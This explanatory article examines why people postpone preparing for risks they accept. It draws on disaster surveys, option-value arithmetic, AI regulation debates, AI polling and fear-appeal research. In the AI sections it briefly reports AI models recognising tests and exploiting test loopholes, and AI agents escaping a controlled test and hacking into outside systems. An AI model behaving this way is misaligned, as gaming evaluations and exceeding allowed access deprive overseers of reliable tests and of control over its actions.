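# Why people put off preparing for serious risks they accept, and how preparation gets done

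## What separates drifting from preparing

Preparedness means the measures that people, companies and governments take before a harmful event so that it does less damage. A household in an earthquake zone might store food and water, strap down its hot water cylinder and agree on a place to meet. Researchers have studied such measures for decades, mostly for natural hazards, and have repeatedly found that many people accept that a hazard is real but do little to prepare for it. People who take the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) seriously can also fail to prepare, and they have far fewer past disasters to learn from.

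Auckland, New Zealand's biggest city, stands on a field of about fifty small volcanoes. Each eruption builds a new volcano in a new place, and scientists cannot tell where until the eruption is imminent, according to *Living with Volcanoes* (2004), an issue of the civil defence ministry's magazine, Tephra. *Risk, Transformation and Adaptation* (Paton and Buergelt, 2019) describes a survey of 400 residents, conducted as part of an evaluation of a volcano preparedness programme. In the survey, 92% acknowledged that an eruption could affect them, but 94% did not prepare.

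Those percentages come from a retelling almost twenty years after the fieldwork, which was most likely the Auckland Volcanic Hazard Management Survey. Ballantyne, Paton and colleagues reported that survey in *Information on volcanic and earthquake hazards* (2000). They telephoned 405 people in February and March 1999, then interviewed a different sample of 405 in May, after a public campaign about the volcanic field and how to prepare for its effects. Because the samples differed, the researchers called their conclusions tentative. Some people in the second round may never have noticed the campaign, so the survey doesn't show that 94% of Aucklanders heard a warning and ignored it.

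Paton and Buergelt's third and most important figure is that 63% of the people who had not prepared (237 people) said they had no intention of doing so. The other 139 or so, roughly a third of everyone surveyed, had not ruled it out, and some of them were probably putting it off. A reminder would probably not have helped the 237 who had already decided. Paton and Buergelt attribute the refusals to unrealistic optimism, the belief that misfortune mostly strikes other people, and to risk compensation, which means taking less care because something else seems to provide protection. *Creating a Resilient New Zealand* (Finnis, 2004), a review for the civil defence ministry, adds that residents were less concerned after the campaign because they thought preparation was the job of the agencies that ran it.

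Preparation is also low outside Auckland and for hazards other than volcanoes. A year after the 2011 Christchurch earthquake, according to Paton and Buergelt, the national statistics office surveyed people in areas still exposed to aftershocks and found that 75% had made no preparations. New Zealand's civil defence minister said in a 2013 speech that 17% of residents were fully prepared for an emergency (Kaye, in *Managing Volcanic Risk in Auckland*). *Factors related to earthquake preparedness of households based on social-cognitive theory constructs* (Rezabeigi Davarani, Nekoei-Moghadam and colleagues, 2023) cites studies from Iran, China, Australia and New Zealand in which most households were unprepared. These figures measure what people have done by a certain date, and people who have done equally little can have quite different attitudes to preparing.

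### Drift, deliberate waiting and deliberate preparation

People drift when they accept a risk but put off acting on it without deciding to wait. They wait deliberately when they decide to postpone, state a reason, and set a date or event that ends the wait. They prepare deliberately when they name specific actions and assign a date, resources, a responsible person and a way to check completion.

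Three hypothetical families in Auckland accept that an eruption could cut off their water, but in early December none of them has stored any. The first family has talked about an emergency kit since the autumn and expects to get round to it. The second is moving house at the end of January and sees no point in carrying heavy water containers across the city, so the parents have agreed to set up the kit in the week after the move, or at once if volcanologists report unrest. The third has ordered containers that arrive this Friday, and one of the parents will fill them on Saturday. Only the first family is drifting, even though all three homes are still without stored water.

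This is hard to tell from surveys too. In *A means-end chain theory analysis of hazard cognitions and preparedness*, Paton and Johnston (2008) asked 255 residents of Napier, New Zealand, about 30 preparedness items. For each item, residents could answer "have adopted", "may adopt" or "will not adopt". All three Auckland families could honestly choose "may adopt" for stored water. Having supplies doesn't always show that someone has been preparing, either. Paton and Johnston point out that a portable radio or a shelf of tinned food may reflect ordinary shopping habits, and that people who count such things as preparation may overestimate how ready they are and pay less attention to advice.

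The 237 Aucklanders who said they had no intention of preparing fit none of the three definitions, and their refusal seems to need its own explanation. In *When good intentions turn bad*, Paton, Smith and Johnston (2005) tested a model of earthquake preparation and concluded that people decide to prepare and decide not to through separate reasoning processes, so refusers don't merely lack motivation. Paton and Johnston therefore say a programme needs one set of measures to weaken the reasons against preparing and another to help people who already want to prepare, which means that asking refusers to pick a date probably won't work.

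People who are drifting can sincerely say they're waiting for a better time. The way to tell is to ask what would end the wait. A real wait can also turn into drift. If the second family's move is delayed until March and nobody sets a new date for the kit, the family has started to drift without deciding to.

### The steps from accepting a risk to being prepared

To prepare for a risk, a person has to believe it is real, intend to act, choose a date, choose a first step, take it, and keep going. Psychologists of natural hazards usually work with fewer stages. In the model that Finnis recommends, which Paton and colleagues developed in New Zealand, a sense of risk, anxiety, and the habit of thinking and talking about hazards first motivate people to prepare. Those who also believe that their actions would help, and that they can carry them out, then form an intention, which leads to preparation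 unless the next disaster seems too far off. The longer list divides the step from intention to preparation because a person with a firm intention can still lack a date, or have a date and not know where to begin.

People stop at each of these steps for different reasons. Some never come to believe in the risk. In parts of Australia where earthquakes and tsunamis are rare, Paton and Buergelt found residents who did not accept that the hazard existed. Others believe but form no intention to prepare. Finnis collected explanations that people in the United States and New Zealand gave for not preparing, and several fit here, such as "No amount of preparedness will help" or the assurance that Civil Defence will be there. Choosing a date is hard when an event may come tomorrow or in three hundred years, because no date stands out. People often fail to take the first practical step because it is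 too vague, and Finnis cites studies in which people were more likely to prepare when they received specific details of what to do.

Preparing also requires action, and people give different reasons for not doing more. Mileti and Darlington surveyed households in the San Francisco Bay Area in 1992, after scientists had warned of a major earthquake there, and received 806 replies. Finnis reports the reasons respondents gave for not having done more: 32% lacked the money, 30% thought they were as ready as they could be, 25% lacked the time and 24% thought that more would not help. Each reason calls for a different kind of help, though people who thought they were as ready as they could be may have needed none. These answers deserve some suspicion, because it is more comfortable to tell a researcher "I don't have time" than "I don't think it matters". Finnis also notes that most people who fail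 to prepare have several reasons at once.

Maintaining preparations is the step that campaign organisers most easily forget. The warning to Bay Area households was a newspaper insert in 1990, and Finnis doubts whether people who stocked up on food, water and batteries then still had usable supplies ten years later. Group efforts lapse too. Paton and Buergelt describe how residents organised themselves to deal with the emergency in Christchurch after the 2011 earthquake and in Tasmania after the 2013 wildfires, and how these arrangements dissolved within a few months.

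The six steps are a simplification, and people do not always take them in order. Some fill water containers because a neighbour does and only later think about the risk. Recent data still show a gap between the early steps and the late ones. *Earthquake preparedness and earthquake-related anxiety among emergency department patients* (Demirci, Akın and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,964 patients at a hospital in Türkiye using a list of 15 items. Some items were knowledge, such as where the local assembly point is, and others were practical measures, such as fixing cabinets to the wall. The typical patient reported nine of the 15, and knowledge was common, more so than practical measures. The sample was limited to emergency department patients who agreed to take part, so the exact numbers are only a rough guide.

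### Four ideas about delay

Discounting means giving a cost or benefit less weight the further away it is. Almost everyone does it, and it can be sensible. It makes preparation look less worthwhile, since the effort comes now and the payoff may be decades away. But a person who discounts at a steady rate does not change plans just because the day has arrived. If on Monday they would rather fill the containers this Saturday than a week later, they will still prefer that on Saturday morning.

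Present bias is extra weight on costs and benefits felt now, beyond steady discounting of the future. On Monday the hour of work on Saturday looks trivial beside three days without water. On Saturday morning the hour has become a cost felt now, and the following Saturday looks like a much better day for it. The volcano is exactly as dangerous as it was on Monday. A week later the same thing can happen again, and in this way someone can put off a job for years without ever deciding against it. (Economists express the extra weight as a number, β, which comes in with the choice of a starting date.)

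Procrastination is voluntarily delaying an intended action while expecting to be worse off for the delay. This is narrower than the everyday meaning. The 237 Auckland refusers were not procrastinating, because they never intended to act. The family waiting until it moves house is not procrastinating either, because it expects to gain from the delay. Someone who forgets has not chosen to delay. Drift includes procrastination, but also forgetting, and accepting a risk without ever forming an intention to act. Present bias is one possible cause of procrastination.

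The intention-behaviour gap is either the share of stated intentions that people do not carry out or the weak link between changes in intention and changes in behaviour. Measuring it requires asking people what they intend and checking later what they did, and Finnis could cite very little hazard research that did this. One study, by Farley and colleagues in 1993, found that people who planned to prepare after an earthquake prediction did carry out their plans. Finnis also summarises a New Zealand survey from October 2003, in which people who rated their earthquake risk as high but had not acted most often gave other priorities and laziness as their reasons. That sounds much more like drift than the Auckland refusals do, although it does not show how many intentions fail.

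### Five questions that test for preparation

Since an empty cupboard cannot settle whether a family is drifting, the test has to look at the plan. The following five questions are this reference's own working tool, and nobody has validated them as a scale:

1. Which action?
2. By when?
3. With what resources?
4. Who is responsible?
5. What would show that it was done?

The first Auckland family, two adults and two children, meets none of the five criteria. Their plan so far is "we should get an emergency kit". A kit is a collection of things, so the plan doesn't specify what anyone will do. It also has no date, no money, no person responsible and no way to tell when it is finished.

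In the checklist in Tephra, the ministry advised households to keep enough food and water for three days, with at least three litres of water per person per day, and to renew both every twelve months. A family of four therefore needs at least 36 litres of water. In a plan that passes the test, the action might be to store 36 litres of drinking water in the hall cupboard, with a deadline of Saturday 12 December. The resources are four ten-litre containers, bought with that week's shopping money, and an hour of one adult's time. The mother is responsible. The job is done when the full containers are in the cupboard, each labelled with its filling date so the family knows when to replace the water.

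Another reason to start with water is that a family could easily consider its emergency kit complete without having stored any. When Paton and Johnston analysed how their Napier respondents grouped preparedness items, stored water was not grouped with the rest of the kit, even though official advice puts it there.

Households tend to have trouble with the question of who is responsible, because two adults can each assume the other is handling it. In public bodies, the problem is often a lack of resources. When Finnis wrote, 86 local councils were responsible for civil defence education in New Zealand. Some ran radio campaigns, newspaper advertising and school visits, while others had done little because they lacked the resources. A council without resources could have specified the action and the official responsible for it and still not have been preparing in any useful sense.

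A plan can pass the test and still be unwise, as when a family stores its 36 litres on time but has prepared for the wrong emergency. Failing the test isn't always a fault, because a family that is deliberately waiting has no action to name yet. That family needs only a reason to wait and a date or event that ends the wait, after which all five questions apply.

### What "AI risk" covers

AI risk is a looser term than volcanic risk, and here it covers three different dangers. Job loss means that AI takes over work that people do for a living. Misuse means that people use AI to do harm, such as by breaking into computer systems or developing weapons. Loss of human control means that AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, who can no longer stop or correct them.

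A person can accept one of these dangers and doubt another without contradiction. A translator may be certain that translation work is disappearing and think loss of control is science fiction. A security official may worry about misuse and expect the labour market to cope. Asking either of them whether they "accept AI risk" would produce a muddled answer. So would asking whether they are prepared for it, because the dangers call for different actions. Six months of savings would help a translator who loses a job but do nothing to keep an AI system under control. The five questions therefore need to be asked about each danger separately. A translator who has started to retrain but done nothing about loss of control is not drifting, because they are preparing for the danger they accept and don't believe in the other.

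## Deciding whether to act now or wait

The Auckland family gains a little convenience by putting off its emergency kit until after the house move, but people who delay preparing for a serious risk usually hope to gain information. The threat may turn out to be imaginary, or better protection may become available, and they can't recover money already spent on the wrong kind. Economists worked out in the 1970s when this is a good enough reason to wait, and their conditions are stricter than "let's wait and see" suggests.

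### What waiting is worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a piece of wilderness when nobody yet knows how much people will value it. Development destroys the wilderness permanently, but land left alone can still be developed later. If decision-makers may learn more in the meantime, leaving the land alone has some extra value that they would miss if they only compared today's best estimates.

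Economists call that extra value quasi-option value. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defines it in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only when the outcome is uncertain, the decision is hard to reverse and waiting can bring new information. Someone who can easily undo a decision may as well act now, and there is nothing to gain from waiting if they will know no more next year.

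A similar idea developed separately in finance and became widely known through Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book on investment under uncertainty. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) examines how the two ideas are related. For example, a company may be considering buying a trawler, which is useless for anything but fishing, and expect it to earn slightly more than it costs. Buying now gives up the chance to see first whether fish stocks recover. The company should buy now only if the expected profit is greater than the value of that chance, so waiting can be right even when a project looks worthwhile on average.

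The same reasoning can favour acting at once. A country that cuts pollution now can resume polluting if it later learns that the ecosystem mattered little, but if it waits and the ecosystem collapses, it can't undo the loss after learning that the ecosystem mattered. Here early action keeps the choice open. Most decisions about preparing for serious risks are irreversible either way, since money spent is gone and the harm from waiting may be permanent, so the principle of keeping options open can't guide the decision without some numbers.

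### A worked example

Suppose a homeowner hears that the slope behind the house may be unstable, and the chance that it is unstable is 50%. An unstable slope will eventually give way and do $100,000 of damage. A retaining wall that would prevent all of the damage costs $30,000. A geologist will monitor the slope for a year for free and will then know for certain whether it is unstable. If it is, there is a 10% chance that it gives way during that year.

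Never building the wall costs 0.5 × 100 = 50 in expectation. Building it now costs 30. If the owner waits, and is certain to build on bad news, there are three possible outcomes:

- The slope is stable (probability 0.5). The owner spends nothing.
- The slope is unstable and gives way during the year (0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05). The owner loses 100, which adds 5 to the expected cost.
- The slope is unstable but holds for the year (0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45). The owner builds the wall for 30, which adds 13.5.

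Waiting therefore costs 18.5, compared with 30 for building at once. All of the savings come from the geologist's findings. Without them, an owner whose slope had held for a year would still face a 47% chance that it was unstable and would still want the wall. Waiting would then cost 5 + 0.95 × 30 = 33.5, more than building at once.

Now suppose the owner is like most people and might not get round to it. Call the probability of actually building the wall after bad news *p*. In the third outcome the owner pays 30 with probability *p* and eventually loses 100 with probability 1 − *p*, an average of 30*p* + 100(1 − *p*) = 100 − 70*p*. The expected cost of waiting becomes

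5 + 0.45 × (100 − 70*p*) = 50 − 31.5*p*.

With *p* = 1 this gives 18.5 again, and with *p* = 0 it gives 50, the same as never building. Building now costs 30, so waiting is better only if 50 − 31.5*p* is less than 30, which requires *p* to be above about 0.63. An owner with an even chance of following through has an expected cost of 34.25 from waiting, and should build the wall now. A neighbour with an identical slope should wait if their chance of following through is above that threshold.

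The value of waiting thus depends on whether someone acts on the evidence when it comes. In debates about whether to wait, people tend to take this for granted and focus on how likely the threat is and how good the evidence will be. Realistic values of *p* have to come from research that compares people's intentions with what they later did, such as work with a German household panel.

The danger during the wait matters too:

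| Chance that an unstable slope gives way during the year | Cost of waiting if certain to act | *p* needed for waiting to win |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15 | 0.57 |
| 10% | 18.5 | 0.63 |
| 25% | 23.75 | 0.76 |
| 40% | 29 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 32.5 | waiting never wins |

An owner who follows through less than 57% of the time should not wait, even if nothing can go wrong during the year. Missed warnings make waiting less worthwhile in the same way as failing to act on them. If the geologist detects only 80% of unstable slopes and the owner acts on 75% of warnings, the chance that an unstable slope leads to a wall is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, which is too low to justify waiting.

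The figure of 30 for acting now assumes that the owner really does build now. Suppose the owner only intends to, does so with probability *p*, and otherwise never returns to the matter. The expected cost is then 30*p* + 50(1 − *p*) = 50 − 20*p*, which is always more than the expected cost of waiting, 50 − 31.5*p*. So an unreliable person gains nothing by replacing "I'll do it next year" with "I'll do it soon"; the gain comes from signing the builder's contract today. The owner could also wait but raise *p*. If paying 2 now for a builder's firm quote and planning permission raised *p* from 0.5 to 0.9, the expected cost of waiting would fall from 34.25 to 23.65, including the 2.

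### Some work keeps better than other work

Unlike the homeowner, who has only one thing to buy, people worried about a large and distant risk can choose among many kinds of work, and some are best done earlier than others. The philosopher Toby Ord made this argument in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. Existential risks are those that threaten human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation.

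Ord's reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Someone who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may find that the danger came from something else, or that ordinary researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought specific research done now could quite plausibly be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

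Other kinds of work are worth more when done early. A movement heading in the wrong direction loses less if it changes course soon. Training pays off for longer at the start of a career. Recruiting can compound, and Ord thought an early hour of it might produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research has to be done in sequence, so adding people at the end can't make up for a late start, although he was least sure how much this mattered. He concluded that people should begin by building money, skills, influence and a better sense of direction, which remain useful whatever the threat turns out to be, and leave most of the specific work until later.

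This is roughly the homeowner's planning permission on a larger scale. But the homeowner's geologist reports after a year whatever the owner does, whereas people have to produce knowledge about AI risk. If everyone waits for better evidence, there will be less of it. Ord accepted that some specialist research might be needed early to find out whether a risk was credible at all, and one reader replied that concrete research teaches things that no amount of abstract theorising would.

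Ord's advice also depended on a forecast that now looks inaccurate. Drawing on a survey of experts, he put most AI risk about 25 to 35 years ahead, and said that this made the nearsightedness problem large.

### Two dilemmas about regulating AI

Governments face the homeowner's problem, with the added difficulty that acting gets harder the longer they wait. David Collingridge described this difficulty in 1980. While a technology is new, a government can change how it develops fairly easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, companies and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2023) applied this Collingridge dilemma to AI and concluded that emerging technologies will be regulated in some way, so the real question is when. China's 2017 national AI plan set 2025 as the date for its first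 AI laws, but the country adopted relevant laws in 2021 and 2022.

Shen (2026) argues in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma's Policy Dimension* that AI makes the Collingridge dilemma worse because it develops in quick steps, works in ways that outsiders cannot inspect, and spreads across many sectors where one failure can set off others. The first two traits make it harder to know enough early on, and the spread across sectors makes it harder to change course later.

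The *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote or advised on, describes a related problem called the "evidence dilemma". In its second and latest edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain that AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect. Governments that act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, and governments that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. The report's own evidence has dated quickly. The edition came out in February 2026, drew on research published before December 2025, and estimated that AI agents could reliably finish coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. As of December 2026, that estimate is badly out of date.

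Collingridge's dilemma is mostly about losing the power to act, while the evidence dilemma is mostly about not knowing enough to act well. Bengio and colleagues also report that AI models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. This makes test results less reliable, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. The equivalent in the slope example is a geologist who misses some of the unstable slopes.

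### The case against early measures

People can accept that the risks of AI are real and still oppose early rules on the grounds of option value, because a rule is hard to take back. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser, in *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), point out that governments find it hard to agree on rules and prefer stability to revision, so rules tend to stay in place even when new evidence suggests changing them. If that's right, passing a bad AI law in 2026 is much more like building on the wilderness than like cutting pollution for a year.

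Early measures can also deprive people of benefits that are already available. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that slowing change can gain valuable time, but object when protecting existing arrangements becomes a goal in itself. Their examples are resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI. This harms people who would otherwise have avoided a crash or got help with an eviction notice, and they rarely come up in arguments about AI risk.

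Kapoor and colleagues also give a reason to think there is more time than the pace of AI research suggests. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think AI will transform society only as fast as people and organisations change, which will be slower. New drugs, for example, will still need clinical trials, however fast AI finds them. Two of the three, Narayanan and Kapoor, had already compared AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. The three also see a growing gap between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers. If they are right, governments will see many of the effects coming and can target harms they have observed rather than guessed at.

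Better tools may also become available later. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse generally favor early preparation but concede that some early work would be wasted. For example, if AI is about to speed up drug discovery enormously, there is little point in paying people to search for drug candidates by hand today.

This is a serious case, and it seems strongest when applied to rules that are costly, specific and hard to repeal. It is much weaker as a case for doing nothing. Kapoor and colleagues themselves want dramatic institutional reform, and call society's resilience, its ability to absorb shocks and recover, the most neglected defence against AI risks. Their argument about slow organisations is also more reassuring about job loss than about misuse. A hospital may take years to adopt a new AI system, which gives its staff time to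 adjust, but a criminal who wants to break into the hospital's computers can start using AI without an organisation's approval.

### The case that the window is short

In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord revises his earlier numbers and gives a median date of 2038 for transformative AI, meaning AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress. His 80% range is 3 to 100 years, so he gives a one in ten chance that it arrives within three years. He also cites forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus, where the average expected wait for human-level AI fell from about 50 years to about 5 over five years.

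Ord's most important claim for the decision to wait is that the uncertainty probably won't be resolved until the events are upon us, when only crude and hasty responses will be left. In the slope example, this would be like the geologist reporting on the morning of the landslide. If Ord is right, people who wait will learn almost nothing in time to use it and will still face all of the danger. He compares a government that settles on a convenient forecast to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

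Ord could be wrong about this, because AI is already producing evidence short of catastrophe. According to the Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*, Australia's prime minister announced in the autumn of 2026 that a rogue OpenAI agent had hacked into a government agency in June, the first known case of its kind. More than 20 countries signed a letter saying that AI must stay under human control. It is less clear how much governments can do once they have such evidence. The United States and China set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, but did not agree to slow development.

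MacAskill and Moorhouse explain why some opportunities to prepare disappear before the danger arrives. Negotiating treaties and new institutions takes years, and replacing a political leader or a chief executive takes months or years. Early norms can also last. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote, the last significant agreement on outer space had stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, and they expected major new ones by about 2027. Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the power and resources in a world with superintelligent AI to a 20% chance of getting everything, but a country that had already won would have no reason to share.

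The cases for acting now and for waiting conflict less than they seem to, because they are mostly about different measures. A detailed ban is easy to get wrong and hard to repeal, which is a good reason to wait for evidence and to say in advance what evidence would be enough. Incident reporting, trained officials and negotiating channels take a long time to build and would be useful under many forecasts, so there is little to gain by putting them off. In an August 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord similarly urged governments to hedge against AI arriving early while also building institutions and treaties that may need many years. The two sides still disagree about measures between these, such as costly limits on the most capable systems, where a mistake in either direction could be difficult to undo.

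### When a wait has become drift

Given the slope figures, waiting is a good decision for a government or a household only if it is fairly sure to act later. Nobody can directly observe the probability of acting later, *p*, but there are signs that it is low.

The plainest flaw a plan to wait can have is the lack of a trigger, an observable event fixed in advance that ends the wait. "We will act when the evidence is clearer" is not a trigger, because nobody has said how clear it must be or who will judge. "When we have human-level AI" is only slightly better. Ord compares the approach of human-level AI to walking up a mountain into cloud, which thickens so gradually that the hikers cannot say when they entered it. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that each advance will look too modest to count as the moment, and suggest agreeing beforehand on a marker, such as AI doing half the work of machine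 learning researchers. Someone would still have to measure that share, but people would at least have a number to argue about. Several AI companies have published thresholds of this general kind for their own models.

A wait also becomes drift when its trigger passes and nothing happens, as it would for the Auckland family if their move were delayed and nobody set a new date for the kit. People easily miss this because they remember making a sensible decision to wait. A change in forecasts can also be a trigger. Ord recalls that before ChatGPT, people with long timelines said AI showed no sign of arriving within 30 years and that it was too early to work on controlling it. Many people whose timelines are still considered long now expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years. Anyone who was waiting because AI seemed more than 30 years away should have reconsidered.

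A reason for waiting that changes each time is the hardest sign of procrastination to judge. New facts sometimes do supply a new reason to wait, and a person who checks the old reason, drops it and sets a new date is still waiting deliberately. It looks more like procrastination when each reason appears just as the last one runs out, even if each is true at the time. A translator who never sets a date might put off retraining in 2023 because machine translation is clumsy, in 2025 because clients still want a human to sign off the text, and in 2026 because it is too late to start again.

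## From accepting a risk to intending to act

The translator who keeps finding reasons to postpone retraining at least intends to retrain. Many people who accept a serious risk never form an intention to act. They can describe the danger and say how bad it would be, but not what they plan to do about it. Many people are probably in this position with AI, since most Americans say they are worried about it.

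### What Americans say about AI

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. Other pollsters got similar answers that month. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) describes a survey of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, in which 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. In the same poll, 55% thought slowing AI down would be good and 13% thought it would be bad.

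These answers came amid alarming news about AI. Over the summer OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, and in September a researcher at Anthropic publicly resigned over the danger of extinction. Some of the worry may fade, but much of it is older. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52% of the 3,488 adults surveyed in June were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, and that 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years. But "concerned" is a weak word, since someone who thinks there is a 2% chance of extinction can honestly say they are somewhat concerned about it.

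Most people want someone else to deal with the risks of AI. About eight in ten told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, and 86% told Quinnipiac that companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down. But many don't trust the people who would have to do this. In the AP-NORC survey, 39% trusted neither political party to do a good job with AI, and 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

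The Associated Press also interviewed some of the poll's respondents. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from rural Minnesota, says his main worry is job losses, including his own. He can picture self-driving trucks running on Interstate 35 around the clock. After mentioning the film "Terminator", he says of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

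Theusch clearly accepts the risk and pictures it vividly, so another warning probably wouldn't help him much. He may have plans that he didn't mention to the reporter. But his remark is close to what two theories of fear and self-protection predict.

### Judging the threat, then judging the remedy

In protection motivation theory, which the psychologist Ronald Rogers proposed in 1975, the intention to protect oneself depends on two judgements. *Residents’ Disaster Preparedness after the Meinong Taiwan Earthquake* (Tang and Feng, 2018) describes the first as threat appraisal, in which people judge how severe the harm would be and how likely it is to reach them. The second is coping appraisal, in which they judge whether a protective action would work (response-efficacy) and whether they are able to take it (self-efficacy). "Efficacy" on its own covers both beliefs. People who see a serious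 threat and a workable remedy form an intention to protect themselves, which Rogers called protection motivation.

It helps to think of the two judgements as multiplied together. An Auckland parent may be quite sure that an eruption is coming and still store no water, either because they think a few bottles would be useless under falling ash, or because they have nowhere to put them. If efficacy is near zero, making the volcano sound twice as dangerous produces twice almost nothing. A small gain in efficacy could do much more. (The real relationship is not as tidy as a multiplication, but the theory does imply that a warning alone often won't be enough.)

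Rogers's theory explains why someone without a remedy does not prepare, but it explains less about what that person does with the fear. The communication scholar Kim Witte addressed this in the 1990s with the extended parallel process model, which combines protection motivation theory with an older account of fear. As *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* explains the model, people who feel seriously threatened and believe in a remedy turn to danger control, which means they look for information, make plans and act. People who feel just as threatened but see no remedy turn to fear control. They manage their fear without reducing the danger, by avoiding the subject, rejecting the message or telling themselves it is exaggerated.

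Suppose two translators read the same article about AI taking over their work. One knows of a course in court interpreting, thinks she could pass it, and looks up the fees. The other can't think of anything else she could do for a living. She decides that journalists always exaggerate and stops opening articles about AI. She feels better, but her income is still just as much at risk.

An observer would find it hard to tell her from someone who never believed in the risk, and a campaign organiser who saw her lack of interest might well conclude that she needed a stronger warning. If Witte is right, a stronger warning would make things worse.

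### Whether frightening people works

Psychologists have argued for decades about fear appeals, messages that present a serious threat and recommend a way to avoid it. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, opponents such as Kok and colleagues hold that fear appeals provoke defensive reactions and work only in rare cases, while supporters argue that they improve attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favoured fear appeals, but the Drug Free Action Alliance thought they didn't work.

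The largest review of the evidence favours supporters of fear appeals. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) is a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many studies. It covered experiments on attitudes, intentions and behaviour from between 1962 and 2014, drawn from 127 research articles with 248 separate samples and more than 27,000 people (University of Illinois, *There is something to fear*, 2015). Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, said that fear appeals fail in very few circumstances and that there were "no identifiable circumstances under which they backfire".

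This seems to conflict with Witte's model, which predicts that fear without efficacy backfires. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because people in an experiment read the message they are given. People at home can change the channel, and a study that hands everyone a leaflet will miss much of this avoidance. Fear appeals also usually recommend an action, such as getting a vaccine or quitting smoking. Many warnings about AI recommend no action, or one that only a government could take. So the meta-analysis is good evidence that frightening messages do some good when they come with a remedy, but weaker evidence about their effect when they don't.

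It is less clear how much fear appeals change what people do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles, 42 of them from 2020 to 2024. Fear appeals generally led people to seek more information, improved their attitudes and strengthened their intentions. Only one of the articles measured behaviour, and that gap is more telling than the article's result. In that study, by Sato and Takasaki, health educators' flipcharts with a fear appeal led to no more tetanus vaccinations than flipcharts without one. A single null result does not prove much, although vaccination should be an easy case because it works and takes a few minutes.

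Some psychologists doubt that fear directly causes action. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, a meta-analysis of road safety experiments, discusses a proposal by Baumeister and colleagues that fear works mainly as feedback. A driver who overtakes on a bend and narrowly misses a truck is frightened, thinks back over the decision, and learns not to overtake on bends. On this view, fear is useful because it follows a particular mistake. Few people have had a near miss with AI that would teach them anything so specific, and they cannot learn what to do next from a general dread of it.

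### What predicted preparation after an earthquake

Tang and Feng tested protection motivation theory on residents of Tainan, Taiwan, who had been in the city when the Meinong earthquake killed 117 people there on 6 February 2016. The researchers collected 286 usable questionnaires between October 2016 and July 2017. Residents rated their agreement with statements on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged the answers into scores for perceived risk, self-efficacy, response-efficacy, obstacles, intention and actual preparation. The average score was 3.5 for intention and only 2.6 for preparation.

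The correlations between these scores (where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) show where acceptance of the risk ran out:

| | Correlation with intention | Correlation with actual preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Self-efficacy | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Response-efficacy | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Obstacles | −0.37 | −0.32 |

In Tainan, people who felt more at risk intended to prepare slightly more but had done hardly any more preparation. Answers about risk varied nearly as much as answers about self-efficacy, so similar levels of fear don't fully explain the weak result.

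Tang and Feng then fitted a statistical model to separate direct effects on preparation from effects that ran through intention. Self-efficacy and obstacles had direct effects of similar size in opposite directions. Perceived risk and response-efficacy had no direct effects, only small indirect ones through intention. The researchers suggest that response-efficacy had little effect because people may believe in emergency kits but doubt that a kit would save them if the building collapsed. Since self-efficacy and obstacles had the main direct effects, Tang and Feng recommend drills and workshops over further messages about how severe the risk is.

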